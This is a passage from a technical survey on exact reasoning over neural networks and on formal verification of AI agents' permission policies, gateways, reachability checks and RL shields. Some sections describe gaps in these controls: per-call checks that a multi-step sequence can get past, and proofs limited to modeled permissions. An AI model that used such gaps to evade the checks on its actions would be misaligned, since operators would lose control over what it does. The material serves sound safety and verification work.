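The same reasoning gives a general size limit for neurons with whole-number weights. Let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. The running sum is always a whole number between the sum of the negative weights and the sum of the positive ones, so it takes at most W + 1 different values. The diagram has one level for each of the n inputs, so it has at most n(W + 1) decision nodes, and a program can build it in O(nW) time. For the neuron above, n is 3 and W is 4, so the limit is 15 nodes.

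### Why precision is costly

Trained weights are rarely whole numbers. A program can convert them by multiplying them all by a power of ten and dropping the remaining decimals. With two decimal places, the original neuron has the weights 115, 95 and −105 and the threshold 52, so W is 367 and the limit rises from 15 nodes to 1,104. Each further digit multiplies the limit by about ten. The actual diagram still has four nodes, because three inputs can produce only a handful of sums. With hundreds of inputs, there are enough combinations for the sums to fill much of the available range.

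A reduction from the subset-sum problem shows that no algorithm is likely to avoid this. Suppose two neurons have the same positive whole-number weights, but one switches on at a total of T and the other at T + 1. They disagree on some input exactly when some of the weights add up to T. Deciding whether any do is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A program that could always compile neurons quickly could solve it by compiling these two and comparing the diagrams. Subset-sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, and the same is true of compiling neurons.

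Shi and colleagues measured the effect with single neurons that took all 256 pixels of a black-and-white image of a handwritten digit as input and classified it as 0 or 1. The neurons were about 97.8% accurate with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The diagrams grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits compilation ran out of memory for all ten neurons in the test. Since two digits were enough for high accuracy, an operator who wants exact answers can train at low precision or round to it, but must then deploy the rounded neuron.

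Tang, Hatano and Takimoto (2023), in *Boosting-Based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions*, instead measure difficulty by a neuron's margin, which is large if the neuron's sum never comes close to the threshold, relative to the total size of its weights. The size of their diagram depends on the margin and the number of inputs, not on the number of digits, and the user does not have to choose a variable order. But their method goes through all 2ⁿ input combinations of a neuron with n inputs, so it suits neurons with about a dozen inputs, not hundreds.

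High-precision weights are never strictly necessary in a whole network of step neurons. De Colnet and Marquis prove that a program can translate any such network into one whose weights are all 1 or −1, with only polynomial growth in size. They warn that the translation may be impractical. It also adds neurons, which moves the difficulty from the individual neurons to the connections between them.

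### Whole networks on digit images

To compile a network of step neurons, Shi and colleagues first compile each neuron, then connect the results the way the network connects the neurons. This produces an ordinary circuit, in which neurons that share inputs feed into the same gates, so the circuit has to be compiled again. They do this from the bottom up with SDDs.

Their 2020 experiments showed early on that this can work on more than toy inputs. The images had 16 × 16 black or white pixels, and each network had to distinguish two digits. The networks were convolutional, meaning that they slid small filters over the image. A 3 × 3 filter reduced the image to a 7 × 7 grid, a 2 × 2 filter reduced that to 3 × 3, and a final neuron took the nine values as input. No neuron had more than nine inputs, so compiling each one exactly was easy. The researchers trained the networks with smooth activations,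 then replaced these with step functions.

A network that classified images as 0 or 1 with 98.74% accuracy compiled to an SDD with 5,900 nodes. For one image of a 0, three white pixels were a sufficient reason for the classification. With those three fixed, the network classifies the image as 0 however the other 253 pixels are set, even when they are filled in to look like a 1. Some pixels never affect the classification of any image, including many along the right and bottom edges that no filter reaches.

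They then trained two networks of the same design to tell 1 from 2, starting from different random values:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Average flips to reverse a decision, all images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Average flips, test images only | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Most flips needed for any image | 27 | 13 |

The accuracies differ by only 1.25 percentage points, but Network 1 is more than three times as robust on average over all 2²⁵⁶ images. Almost all of those images are random noise, and Tang and colleagues argue that this average has little practical meaning. They propose averaging over a sample of real data instead. On the test images, Network 1 is still 1.7 times as robust. This comparison doesn't require compilation, because a satisfiability solver can find the distance for one image at a time.

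### Compiling the neighborhood of one image

If a network is too large to compile for every input, a program can compile it for the inputs near one image. Shih did this for a network that distinguished 0 from 8 on 16 × 16 images. The program learned the diagram by proposing one, using a satisfiability solver to find an input on which the diagram and the network disagreed, and correcting the diagram. The network gave the same answer for all 2,796,417 images within three pixel flips of one picture of a 0. Of the about 378 billion images within six flips, exactly 20,413,779, or 0.005%, got a different answer. The diagram used for this count had 1,469 nodes.

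*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) builds the diagrams directly from the network's structure, which proved much faster. The networks are binarized, so each neuron is on when at least k of its n inputs have the right value. A BDD for this only has to record how many inputs have been right and how many wrong so far, which takes at most k(n − k + 1) nodes. The neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 is on when at least two of A, B and ¬C are true, and the formula gives 2 × 2 = 4 nodes, as before. Even a neuron with 784 inputs needs at most about 154,000 nodes.

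Joining the layers is far more expensive. The program builds a diagram that relates the inputs to the first layer's outputs, joins it with the diagram for the next layer, and eliminates the variables in between. Zhang and colleagues tested this on networks that recognize all ten digits, with images scaled down to different sizes. When they compiled for all possible inputs, they got these results:

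| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Test accuracy | Time | BDD nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12% | Almost none | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 29% | 0.78 seconds | 18,864 |
| 36 | 15 + 10 | 27% | 10,925 seconds | 152,830,875 |
| 64 | 10 | 49% | Over 8 hours (stopped) | |

None of the networks that compiled fully was of practical use, since guessing would be right 10% of the time. Restricting the inputs to a few pixel flips around one image made much larger networks feasible. The program handled every case with up to four flips, 75 of 80 with five and 48 of 80 with six. One of the largest networks had 784 inputs, 180 hidden neurons and 88% accuracy. For six flips on this network, the program took about four minutes per image on average, and each neighborhood contains about 320 trillion images. For eight of the ten test images, no change of up to six pixels altered the network's answer.

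The width of the layers mattered more than the number of inputs. That 784-input network had only 30 neurons in its first hidden layer. Compiling a network with 100 inputs and 100 hidden neurons ran out of memory at six flips for all ten images, although each neighborhood held only 1.3 billion images. Compilation may not be worthwhile for neighborhoods of these sizes. At four flips, each neighborhood held about 4 million images, and the program needed 11 minutes per neighborhood. Running such a small network on all 4 million would probably take seconds.

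### Comparison with an approximate counter

Zhang and colleagues compared their exact counts with those of NPAQ, a 2019 tool that translates a binarized network into CNF and counts approximately. They set NPAQ to return an estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time. Of the 115 cases that NPAQ finished, its estimate was within that range in 89 (77%), too high in 19 and too low in 7. The exact method was 5 to 1,340 times as fast.

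At a success rate of exactly 80%, we would expect 92 successes, and chance could easily explain a shortfall of three. The 77% is still surprising, because approximate counters usually do much better than their guarantee.

There is also some reason to doubt the exact counts. For one 100-input network, Zhang and colleagues report that 97% of the images within four flips of a test image were misclassified, on average over ten test images. Elsewhere they report at most 3% for four of the same ten, so the two figures cannot both be right. A certificate for each count would have shown which figure was correct.

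### Exact counting since then

Newer tools have made progress on the benchmark that came with NPAQ, which has 960 questions about how many small changes to an image fool a binarized network. Yang and colleagues ran several counters on it in 2025, with 5,000 seconds for each question:

| Counter | Type | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| PBCount | Exact | 0 |
| Ganak | Exact | 424 |
| ApproxMC, on a CNF translation | Approximate | 770 |
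| ApproxMC-BNN, on neurons directly | Approximate | 868 |

A general exact counter can thus answer 44% of these questions, and approximate counting roughly doubles that. Deciding whether any such change exists is much easier, and the solver behind ApproxMC-BNN did so for all 960 questions in at most 75 seconds each. The answer was yes for 835 of them, so the counts are more informative because they distinguish a network that fails on a few images in a billion from one that fails on a third of them.

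For networks with real-valued inputs, a program can measure the share of the input space that violates a requirement, instead of counting inputs one by one. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) calls this share the violation rate and gives an exact algorithm for computing it. A verifier checks whether a region contains inputs that violate the requirement, inputs that satisfy it, or both. If it contains both, the program cuts the region in half and checks each half. Otherwise it labels the whole region safe or unsafe, and at the end it adds up the sizes of the unsafe regions. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses violation rates to tell whether a control network breaks a requirement almost always or only rarely. The splitting method needs no compiled form, but the number of regions can grow very quickly with the number of inputs. If the border between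 safe and unsafe inputs runs diagonally, some regions will contain both kinds however often the program cuts, so in practice it has to stop at a minimum region size.

Quantized networks store each weight and activation in a few bits, typically four or eight, and are much closer to the networks that companies deploy. According to Zhang and colleagues, BDD methods in 2021 could handle only one-bit networks, and work on networks with more bits relied on solvers that decide whether a violation exists. Yang and colleagues still listed quantized networks as future work in 2025.

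The size limit for neurons suggests that the difficulty lies in combining them. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs with values from 0 to 15 and weights from −7 to 7. Each input takes four Boolean variables, for a total of 400, and the running sum can take at most 10,501 values. A diagram that compares this sum with one threshold therefore has at most about 4.2 million nodes, which fits easily in memory. But a layer of 100 such neurons passes 400 bits to the next layer, and a diagram for the whole network must track which combinations of those bits can occur together.

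## Written rules and permissions for AI agents

An auditor can usually get exact answers about a neural network only if it is small or simplified. Written permission rules are much easier to analyze because they are already logical formulas. Companies that deploy AI agents often put these rules in a policy engine, a program outside the agent that allows or rejects each tool call. The engine only evaluates the rules, so anything an auditor proves about the formula also holds for the engine's decisions, provided the formula follows the engine's conventions.

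### From a policy file to a formula

With Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the translation can be very short. As InfoQ (2026) explains, Cedar considers one request at a time and gives the same answer to the same request, whatever happened before. AWS documents how the rules combine: a request passes only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does. An operator could write the tool-call rule in this style as three rules:

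- Permit the call if a person approved it.
- Permit the call if it is reversible.
- Forbid the call if it sends sensitive data to an external address and nobody approved it.

At least one permit must apply, which gives the clause A ∨ R. The prohibition must not apply, which gives the clause A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S. These two clauses are the rule in CNF, so a compiler could take the policy almost as written.

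Other languages combine rules differently. In XACML, an older standard for access control, the policy writer chooses what happens when one rule permits a request and another denies it. The policy can give priority to permissions, to denials, or to the first rule that applies. A request that no rule covers gets a third result, "not applicable".

### Margrave

*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes Margrave, a program that compiles XACML policies into multi-terminal BDDs. Each variable stands for one fact about a request, such as "the user's role is student" or "the action is assign". The terminals are the three possible results, plus a fourth for requests that the auditor has declared impossible. Margrave builds a small diagram for each rule and combines them with Apply, using the policy's own convention for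 resolving conflicts. For example, if permissions take precedence, Apply can stop with "permit" as soon as either diagram reaches that terminal.

Their running example is a university's grading policy. The first version let students receive final grades and let faculty assign and view them. One requirement was that no student can assign a final grade, and Margrave reported a violation. An XACML request can contain several actions, so a student could combine a request to receive a grade, which the policy allowed, with a request to assign one. Fisler and colleagues then restricted each request to one action and one type of grade. This left a single counterexample, a person who was both a student and a faculty member. After they ruled that out too, the policy met all its requirements.

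Both fixes are assumptions about the requests that reach the engine. The software around the engine must enforce the first, and the university must enforce the second when it assigns roles. If either fails to, the proof no longer applies.

### The exact effect of an edit

Checking a policy against requirements finds only the mistakes that someone thought to write a requirement for. Fisler and colleagues therefore added change-impact analysis, which compares two versions of a policy without any requirements. Margrave combines the two versions' diagrams into one with 16 terminals, one for each pair of old and new results. For example, all requests that changed from denied to permitted end at the same terminal.

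In the grading example, a careless edit gave teaching assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave listed eight kinds of request that had changed from "not applicable" to "permit", four of which involved final grades. An administrator who had meant to let assistants handle only internal grades would see the mistake immediately.

The same analysis works on the tool-call rule. Suppose users complain that the agent stops too often, and the operator drops the reversibility condition, so that the second rule permits any call. The clause A ∨ R disappears and only A ∨ ¬E ∨ ¬S remains. With two possible results for each version, there are four kinds of change:

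| Old rule | New rule | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Permit | 11 |
| Block | Permit | 3 |
| Permit | Block | 0 |
| Block | Block | 2 |

The new rule permits 14 settings instead of 11. The zero proves that the edit only loosens the rule. The three new permissions all concern calls that are irreversible and that nobody approved:

- internal calls that handle harmless data
- internal calls that handle sensitive data
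- external calls that send harmless data

The second group includes permanently deleting a customer database, which the operator probably did not intend to allow. With the probabilities from the section on d-DNNFs, the permitted share of calls rises from about 78% to 95%. The deletion group accounts for only 2.5 percentage points of that increase, so the size of a change is a poor guide to its danger. Margrave doesn't rank changes. Fisler and colleagues point out that a new permission may be a leak or the purpose of the edit, and only a person who knows the purpose can tell which.

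### Sizes and times

The grading policy is tiny, so Fisler and colleagues also tested Margrave on the access rules of Continue, a program that several academic conferences had used to manage submissions and reviews. These rules had 50 variables, which can be set in about 10¹⁵ ways.

| Step | Time | Nodes in the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the policy and build its diagram | 2,050 milliseconds | 1,268 |
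| Exclude impossible requests | 20 milliseconds | 817 |
| Check each of 12 requirements | Too short to measure | |
| Compare two versions | 2 milliseconds | 1,133 |

Building the diagram took about a thousand times as long as comparing two finished ones. Checking each requirement took no more than about a millisecond, the smallest interval the clock measured, so a thousand more would have added about a second at most. Some of the violations that Margrave found came from how the software was modeled, but others appeared to be real bugs.

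They also tried Alloy, a modeling tool that uses a satisfiability solver. It ran out of memory when given less than a third of the Continue policy. However, they had used Alloy's more expressive features, which create many extra variables, and they acknowledge that a purely Boolean encoding was possible. The result is therefore better evidence about the encoding than about solvers in general, and solvers have improved greatly since 2005.

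Fifty variables was a realistic size at the time. A security specialist at a large American financial company told Fisler and colleagues that its typical policies had 5 to 20 facts of this kind, and at most about 100. A published case study of a European bank seemed to need at least 432. The researchers were optimistic about handling such sizes because hardware engineers regularly used BDDs with hundreds of variables, although success would depend on finding a good variable order.

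The bigger restriction was what the variables could express. Margrave left out complex conditions and most data types, and it treated values such as "student" as names with no further meaning. Encoding data directly would have made the diagrams enormous. The tool's developers later changed direction. The thesis *Margrave*, on the newer version, describes queries that return every scenario in which several policies together produce a given result. The slides *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis* include among the tool's principles using first-order logic, which can make statements about all users or all files, and favoring expressiveness over speed.

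### How solvers handle numbers and text

Agent policies contain many kinds of data that Margrave would have handled poorly, such as file paths, web addresses, port ranges and payment limits. Most current tools use satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) for these, which combines a satisfiability solver with specialized procedures for arithmetic, text and other data types.

Suppose a rule permits a refund of at most $100, or of at most $500 if a manager approves it. An auditor asks whether the rule can permit a refund above $500. The solver first treats "at most 100" and "at most 500" as unrelated variables and finds a satisfying assignment in which the first is true and the second is false. The arithmetic procedure rejects this assignment because no amount is both at most 100 and above 500. The solver adds a clause that excludes the combination, searches again and finds no other assignment,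 so the rule never permits such a refund. If it did, the solver would return an example with a specific amount.

AWS has used this method for years. According to AWS, its IAM Access Analyzer service uses an SMT-based engine called Zelkova to check who can reach a customer's cloud resources. In *Securing the agentic era*, a blog post from August 2026, Google announced a similar tool, built on the SMT solver Z3, for policies written in its Common Expression Language. Google says it released the tool because AI agents can now draft and deploy policies themselves, and an agent may write a policy that passes all the existing tests but fails on other inputs.

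### NVIDIA's policy prover

NVIDIA's *OpenShell* describes a runtime that keeps each agent in a sandbox and checks its outbound requests against a policy. The runtime includes a policy prover, which either proves that the policy's permissions stay within a boundary set by the operator or gives a specific action that crosses it. The prover also takes into account permissions that come from outside service providers, which a person reading only the policy file could easily overlook.

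The guide *Policy Prover* describes how the prover translates the policy into constraints for Z3 and checks whether any combination of values satisfies a dangerous property. The guide gives examples of interactions between lines that can each look harmless alone, such as a writable folder mounted over a read-only one, or a wildcard in a port range that makes a list of allowed connections far too broad.

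Z3 searches for a satisfying assignment for each query instead of compiling the policy into a BDD or d-DNNF, although it can reuse some results from earlier queries. This suits the prover's purpose because a reviewer mainly needs to know whether a proposed change crosses the boundary, and one example is enough to reject it. NVIDIA limits the guarantee to "modeled permissions", so an action that the prover's model leaves out could still cross the boundary.

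### AWS Greenlight and its forerunners

In March, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the first of the company's current tools for agents. Teams describe their rules in ordinary language, the service converts them to Cedar, and a gateway between the agent and its tools checks every request and blocks any that no rule allows. AWS argues that this approach can scale only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behavior.

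Because Cedar evaluates one request at a time, it cannot express limits on a sequence of calls. For example, an agent might read a customer list, which is allowed because the call is reversible and internal, and then send out a summary that some component has labeled harmless. Both calls satisfy the tool-call rule. AWS's newer language, Dogwood, accepts every existing Cedar policy and adds conditions on earlier calls. InfoQ's examples include requiring approval before an action, keeping a running total under a limit, and barring contact with outsiders after the agent has accessed confidential data.

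An operator could add the last of these to the tool-call rule with one more variable, C, which is true if the agent has read confidential data in this session. The gateway would update C, and the decision on each call would still be a Boolean function. Proving that no sequence of permitted calls leaks data is harder, because each call can change the variables for the next one.

AWS Greenlight, released as a preview around the start of December 2026, goes further. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that a language model drafts the rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Greenlight then checks the draft for conflicting rules and for paths to resources outside the agent's approved access. Before accepting a change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. This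 resembles Margrave's change-impact analysis, although the recorded calls show only what an agent has already tried.

Greenlight probably relies on SMT solving too, given AWS's history with Zelkova. The analyst Frank Dickson, quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that a solver checks every order in which the agent could call its tools for one that breaks a rule. It also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together.

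Dickson praises AWS for documenting the assumptions behind these proofs. Greenlight assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a name does not cover another spelling. The permission check covers only one gateway and doesn't show that the agent has no access to another. Some checks end without an answer. Shashi Bellamkonda, another analyst quoted by CBINEWS, adds that a company can turn a refund limit into a rule, but a person still has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers.

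### Turning a company's policy into rules

A language model that translates a written policy into logic can get the meaning wrong. Amazon Science's *Three challenges in machine-based reasoning* describes how a related AWS service, Automated Reasoning checks, reduces this risk. Language models produce several translations of the policy, and a solver tests whether the translations are logically equivalent. If they aren't, the service can ask the user a specific question, such as whether an employee's contract is for at least 20% of full time.

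Comparing translations of a rule is a good use of exact reasoning, because two translations can look almost the same and still disagree on an important case. The comparison cannot catch a mistake that all the translations share. Amazon Science notes that groups of people find it surprisingly hard to agree on what a rule means, and that complex rules and laws often contain contradictions nobody has noticed. In such cases, no translation is correct until somebody decides what the rule should be.

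### When compiling is worth it

An SMT solver is the better tool for answering a single yes-or-no question about a policy with text and numbers. Compilation is more useful when people want counts, complete lists of differences, or answers to very many questions.

For the edit that dropped the reversibility condition, a solver can find one call that the new rule permits and the old one blocked. To find all three newly permitted settings, a program has to exclude each answer and search again, which takes four searches because the last must confirm that there are no more. If each call also had 20 yes-or-no properties that don't affect the decision, the three settings would become about 3.1 million. The BDD of the difference would still have four decision nodes, and one pass over it would count them all. A solver-based program can shorten its list by dropping irrelevant facts from each answer,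 but the resulting groups may overlap, so adding up their sizes could count some settings more than once.

Counts would also help an operator choose between edits. Two proposals might both stay within a boundary like NVIDIA's, while one permits 3 new settings and the other 3,000. With weights estimated from logs, the operator could compare how much extra traffic each would let through. An operator can block an obviously dangerous change without either figure, which may be why the vendors have concentrated on finding violations.

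Neither approach can handle every policy. AWS's documentation for Automated Reasoning checks lists "too complex" as a possible result and gives two common causes, non-linear arithmetic and too many interacting rules. Both also cause trouble for compilers. Multiplying two variable quantities makes BDDs too large in every variable order, and rules that share many variables tend to have high treewidth. The number of rules alone may matter less. LoanLogics, a company that plans to use Greenlight, wants its agents to follow thousands of policies that lenders get from government agencies, investors and banks. If most of those policies concern separate matters, a compiler could treat them almost independently.

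The two methods can also be combined. A solver can find which combinations of conditions are possible, and a compiler can then build the diagram with the impossible ones excluded. In the refund rule, the variables are "at most 100", "at most 500" and "approved by a manager". If they are treated as unrelated, they have 8 settings, of which the rule permits 5. The clause that the solver added, "if at most 100, then at most 500", removes 2 impossible settings, both of which the rule would have permitted, so the correct count is 3 permitted settings out of 6.

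To calculate the share of refund requests the rule permits, the operator has to give each range of amounts its own weight. If requests were spread evenly from $1 to $1,000 in whole dollars, and half of them had a manager's approval, the rule would permit 30% of them, not 50%.

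## Decision policies that act over many steps

Each tool call can change the facts that the next decision depends on, so a gateway that approves calls one at a time may still let an agent reach a forbidden state. Guardrails that check single responses have the same weakness. The operator has to determine which states an agent can reach through any sequence of permitted actions.

Consider an agent whose state consists of three bits:

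- D: the agent has read sensitive data
- A: the agent holds a person's approval
- X: the agent has sent something outside

All three start false, and each action sets one of them to true. The gateway always permits reading data and obtaining approval. It permits sending only if D is false or A is true. The operator wants to confirm that D and X are never both true while A is false.

### Computing every reachable state

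Symbolic reachability answers this by handling whole sets of states at once. A BDD represents a set of states as the function that is true for exactly those states. A second BDD represents the possible transitions, using one copy of the variables for the current state and another (D′, A′, X′) for the next. The formula for sending is

(¬D ∨ A) ∧ X′ ∧ (D′ ↔ D) ∧ (A′ ↔ A)

where ↔ means "has the same value as". The OR of this formula and the ones for reading and approval gives the full transition relation. *Improving BDD Based Symbolic Model Checking with Isomorphism Exploiting Transition Relations* (2011) notes that the most compact variable order often places each variable next to its next-state copy.

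The program starts with the set that contains only the initial state and repeats three steps, using a formula that *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) sets out:

1. Combine the current set with the transition relation using AND. This gives every pair of a state in the set and one of its successors.
2. Eliminate the current-state variables, which leaves only the successors.
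3. Rename the next-state variables and add the successors to the set with OR.

It stops when a round adds nothing, which it can tell by comparing the old and new BDDs.

| Round | New states (bits that are true) | States so far | Decision nodes in the BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | D; A; X | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | D and A; A and X; D and X | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | D, A and X | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing new | 8 | 0 |

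The agent can reach all eight states, including the forbidden one, where D and X hold but A does not. The program works backward through the rounds to recover the path to that state. The agent first sends something and then reads the sensitive data, and the gateway permits both actions.

This is a false alarm, because no sensitive data left the system. The three bits don't record the order of events. The operator can fix this by adding a fourth bit, L, which becomes true if the agent sends something while D is true and A is false. The program then finds that 8 of the 16 states are reachable and that L is false in all of them, so no sequence of permitted actions, however long, causes a leak. If the operator removes the gateway's condition on sending, 10 states become reachable, and the agent can leak data in two steps.

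The proof covers only the transitions included in the model. In this model A stays true once it is set, so one approval covers every later message. An operator who wants a new approval for each message has to reset A after every send. The conclusion also depends on what the bits mean. If X stood for a connection that stays open, the original alarm would have been justified.

The method can handle very large systems because a BDD's size depends on how regular the set is, not on how many states it contains, as the last column of the table shows. The set of all states needs no decision nodes. However, the elimination step can make the diagrams grow enormously (see the section on BDDs). One remedy, described in *Symbolic Model Checking in External Memory* (2025), is to keep a separate, smaller BDD for each kind of transition, although the program then has to apply them one by one. *A Decision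 Diagram Operation for Reachability* (2022) replaces the rounds with a single recursive operation that computes the whole reachable set.

### Turning controllers into trees and diagrams

The analysis so far lets the agent take any permitted action at any time, so a proof of safety holds whatever model controls the agent. If a forbidden state is reachable, the operator may still want to know whether a particular decision policy ever leads to that state. A program can check this by restricting the transitions to the actions that the policy chooses, but it needs the policy in a manageable form. Learned policies are usually neural networks, and policies derived from a formal model are often enormous tables.

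*dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that turns such tables into decision trees. In the main example, a car must never hit the car in front and should preferably stay close behind it. The table for the car's controller takes 418 MB and often lists several safe actions for one state.

| Form of the cruise controller | Size | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
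| Table | About 300,000 lines | None |
| BDD | 1,448 nodes | None |
| Decision tree, standard tests | 987 nodes | None |
| Decision tree, one action per state | 3 nodes | Severe |
| Decision tree, tests from the equations of motion | 11 nodes | None |

The three-node tree is safe, but it only slows the car to its minimum speed. The 11-node tree keeps every action that the table permits, but a person had to supply the form of its tests. This larger tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model of the cars.

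dtControl grows a decision tree until it agrees with the table on every state, whereas machine-learning programs normally stop early so that the tree generalizes. The table's guarantees therefore carry over to dtControl's tree. Dropping some of the permitted actions can make the tree smaller and still preserves safety, but it can break a guarantee that the system eventually reaches a goal. For example, if a state permits both waiting and moving on, the smaller tree might keep only waiting.

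A tree cannot share repeated parts, while a BDD over individual bits hides the meaning of its tests. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, combine the two. They take predicates such as "temperature at most 19" from a learned tree, treat them as BDD variables and merge identical parts. They also remove contradictory paths, such as one on which the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20. These are some of their results, counting only decision nodes:

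| Controller | States | BDD over bits | Decision tree | Predicate diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cruise-latest | 295,615 | 2,115 | 493 | 476 |
| 10rooms | 26,244 | 1,102 | 8,648 | 344 |
| traffic_30m | 16,639,662 | 4,522 | 6,286 | 2,350 |
| echoring | 104,892 | 48,765 | 934 | 970 |
| pnueli-zuck.5 | 303,427 | 59,217 | 85,685 | 72,192 |

Across 25 controllers, the predicate diagrams were on average 77% smaller than BDDs and 16% smaller than trees. Without two of those controllers, 10rooms and traffic_30m, the diagrams and trees are practically equal in average size.

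Neural networks need a different approach, because nobody can list their decisions for every state. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate the network. In each round, the tree controls the system, the network labels each state with the action it would have taken, and VIPER trains a new tree on all the labeled states so far. States where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward get more weight. After many rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

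| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Weighting the costly states made a large difference. On Atari Pong, an older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score.

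The simplified Pong tree had a perfect average over 50 games, but this shows only that its loss rate is probably below 6%. The solver Z3 found that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this fault by adding one node to the tree and then proved, in under five seconds, that the new tree never loses. The corresponding proof for cart-pole is weaker because it covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

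Unlike dtControl's trees, VIPER's trees only approximate the original policy. A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, so the operator has to deploy the tree to rely on the proof. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the tree performs poorly if it cannot imitate the network well. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that people cannot follow the decisions of a very deep tree, even though a program can always list the rules behind an action.

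### Shields

An operator who wants to keep the neural network can put a shield around it, a component that blocks any action after which the system might be unable to avoid a forbidden state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by treating safety as a game between the system and its environment. Their algorithm starts with all states that are not forbidden. It then removes every state in which no action is sure to keep the system inside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The shield permits only actions that are sure to lead to a remaining state.

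Suppose the agent's messages wait in a queue and go out at a time the agent doesn't control. Once the agent has read sensitive data without approval, the next message may leak the data, and the agent can no longer prevent that. A shield would therefore block reading until the agent has approval, even though reading alone leaks nothing.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a 100-liter water tank as one example. Up to 2 liters per second flow in when the valve is open, up to 1 liter per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because up to 6 more liters could flow in before the valve can close again.

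The shield works with any learning algorithm and interferes only when necessary according to the model of the environment. That model can be crude, but it must include everything the environment might do. If water could flow into the tank at 3 liters per second, which the model leaves out, the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Shields that handle uncertain sensors

Shields of this kind treat every fact as certain, while a camera may report an obstacle with 80% probability. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, compute the probability that each action is safe and adjust the policy accordingly. If π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, the new probability is

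π⁺(a) = π(a) × P(safe given a) / P(safe)

where P(safe) is the policy's overall probability of acting safely.

In the driving example, obstacles are in front, on the left and on the right with probabilities 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5. Accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose also that turning into an obstacle always causes a crash, and that braking or doing nothing never does.

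| Action | Original policy | Probability of safety | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Turn left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.15 |
| Turn right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.19 |

The overall probability of safety rises from 0.52 to about 0.68. The car still accelerates more than a quarter of the time, so this shield reduces risk but does not rule out unsafe actions.

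The program compiles the safety rules into a circuit once, and at each step it only needs new probabilities at the leaves. The circuit consists of additions and multiplications, so the program can calculate how a small change at any leaf would affect the result. For example, raising the probability of an obstacle in front by 0.01 lowers the safety of accelerating by 0.009. Training uses these derivatives to adjust the neural network through the circuit, so the network learns about the safety of every available action without trying them all.

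Yang and colleagues tested this on two grid games and a car-racing game. With sensors that were more than 99% accurate, the agent committed 51.3% fewer violations than one trained without a shield, and 24.5% fewer than one whose shield rounded the sensor readings and rejected actions outright. It also scored slightly higher than both. In the racing game, the agent with the rejecting shield committed 18% more violations than the one without a shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia.

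The basic version looks only one step ahead. Looking further made the agent safer, but the circuit grew quickly:

| Steps ahead | Circuit size | Compile time | Evaluation time | Violations (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 116 | 0.29 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,073 | 0.70 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 0.65 |
| 3 | 8,246 | 1.70 seconds | 0.66 seconds | 0.57 |
| 4 | 373,676 | 15.94 seconds | 27.39 seconds | Not reported |

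Compiling is still quick at four steps, but evaluation is too slow. Evaluating once for each of the 600,000 training steps would take about 190 days. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) adds that rules for several steps ahead can be cumbersome to write.

The circuit does exact arithmetic on estimated inputs. A neural network supplies the obstacle probabilities, a person chooses figures such as the 0.9, and the calculation assumes that the basic facts are independent.

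### Learning how an agent behaves

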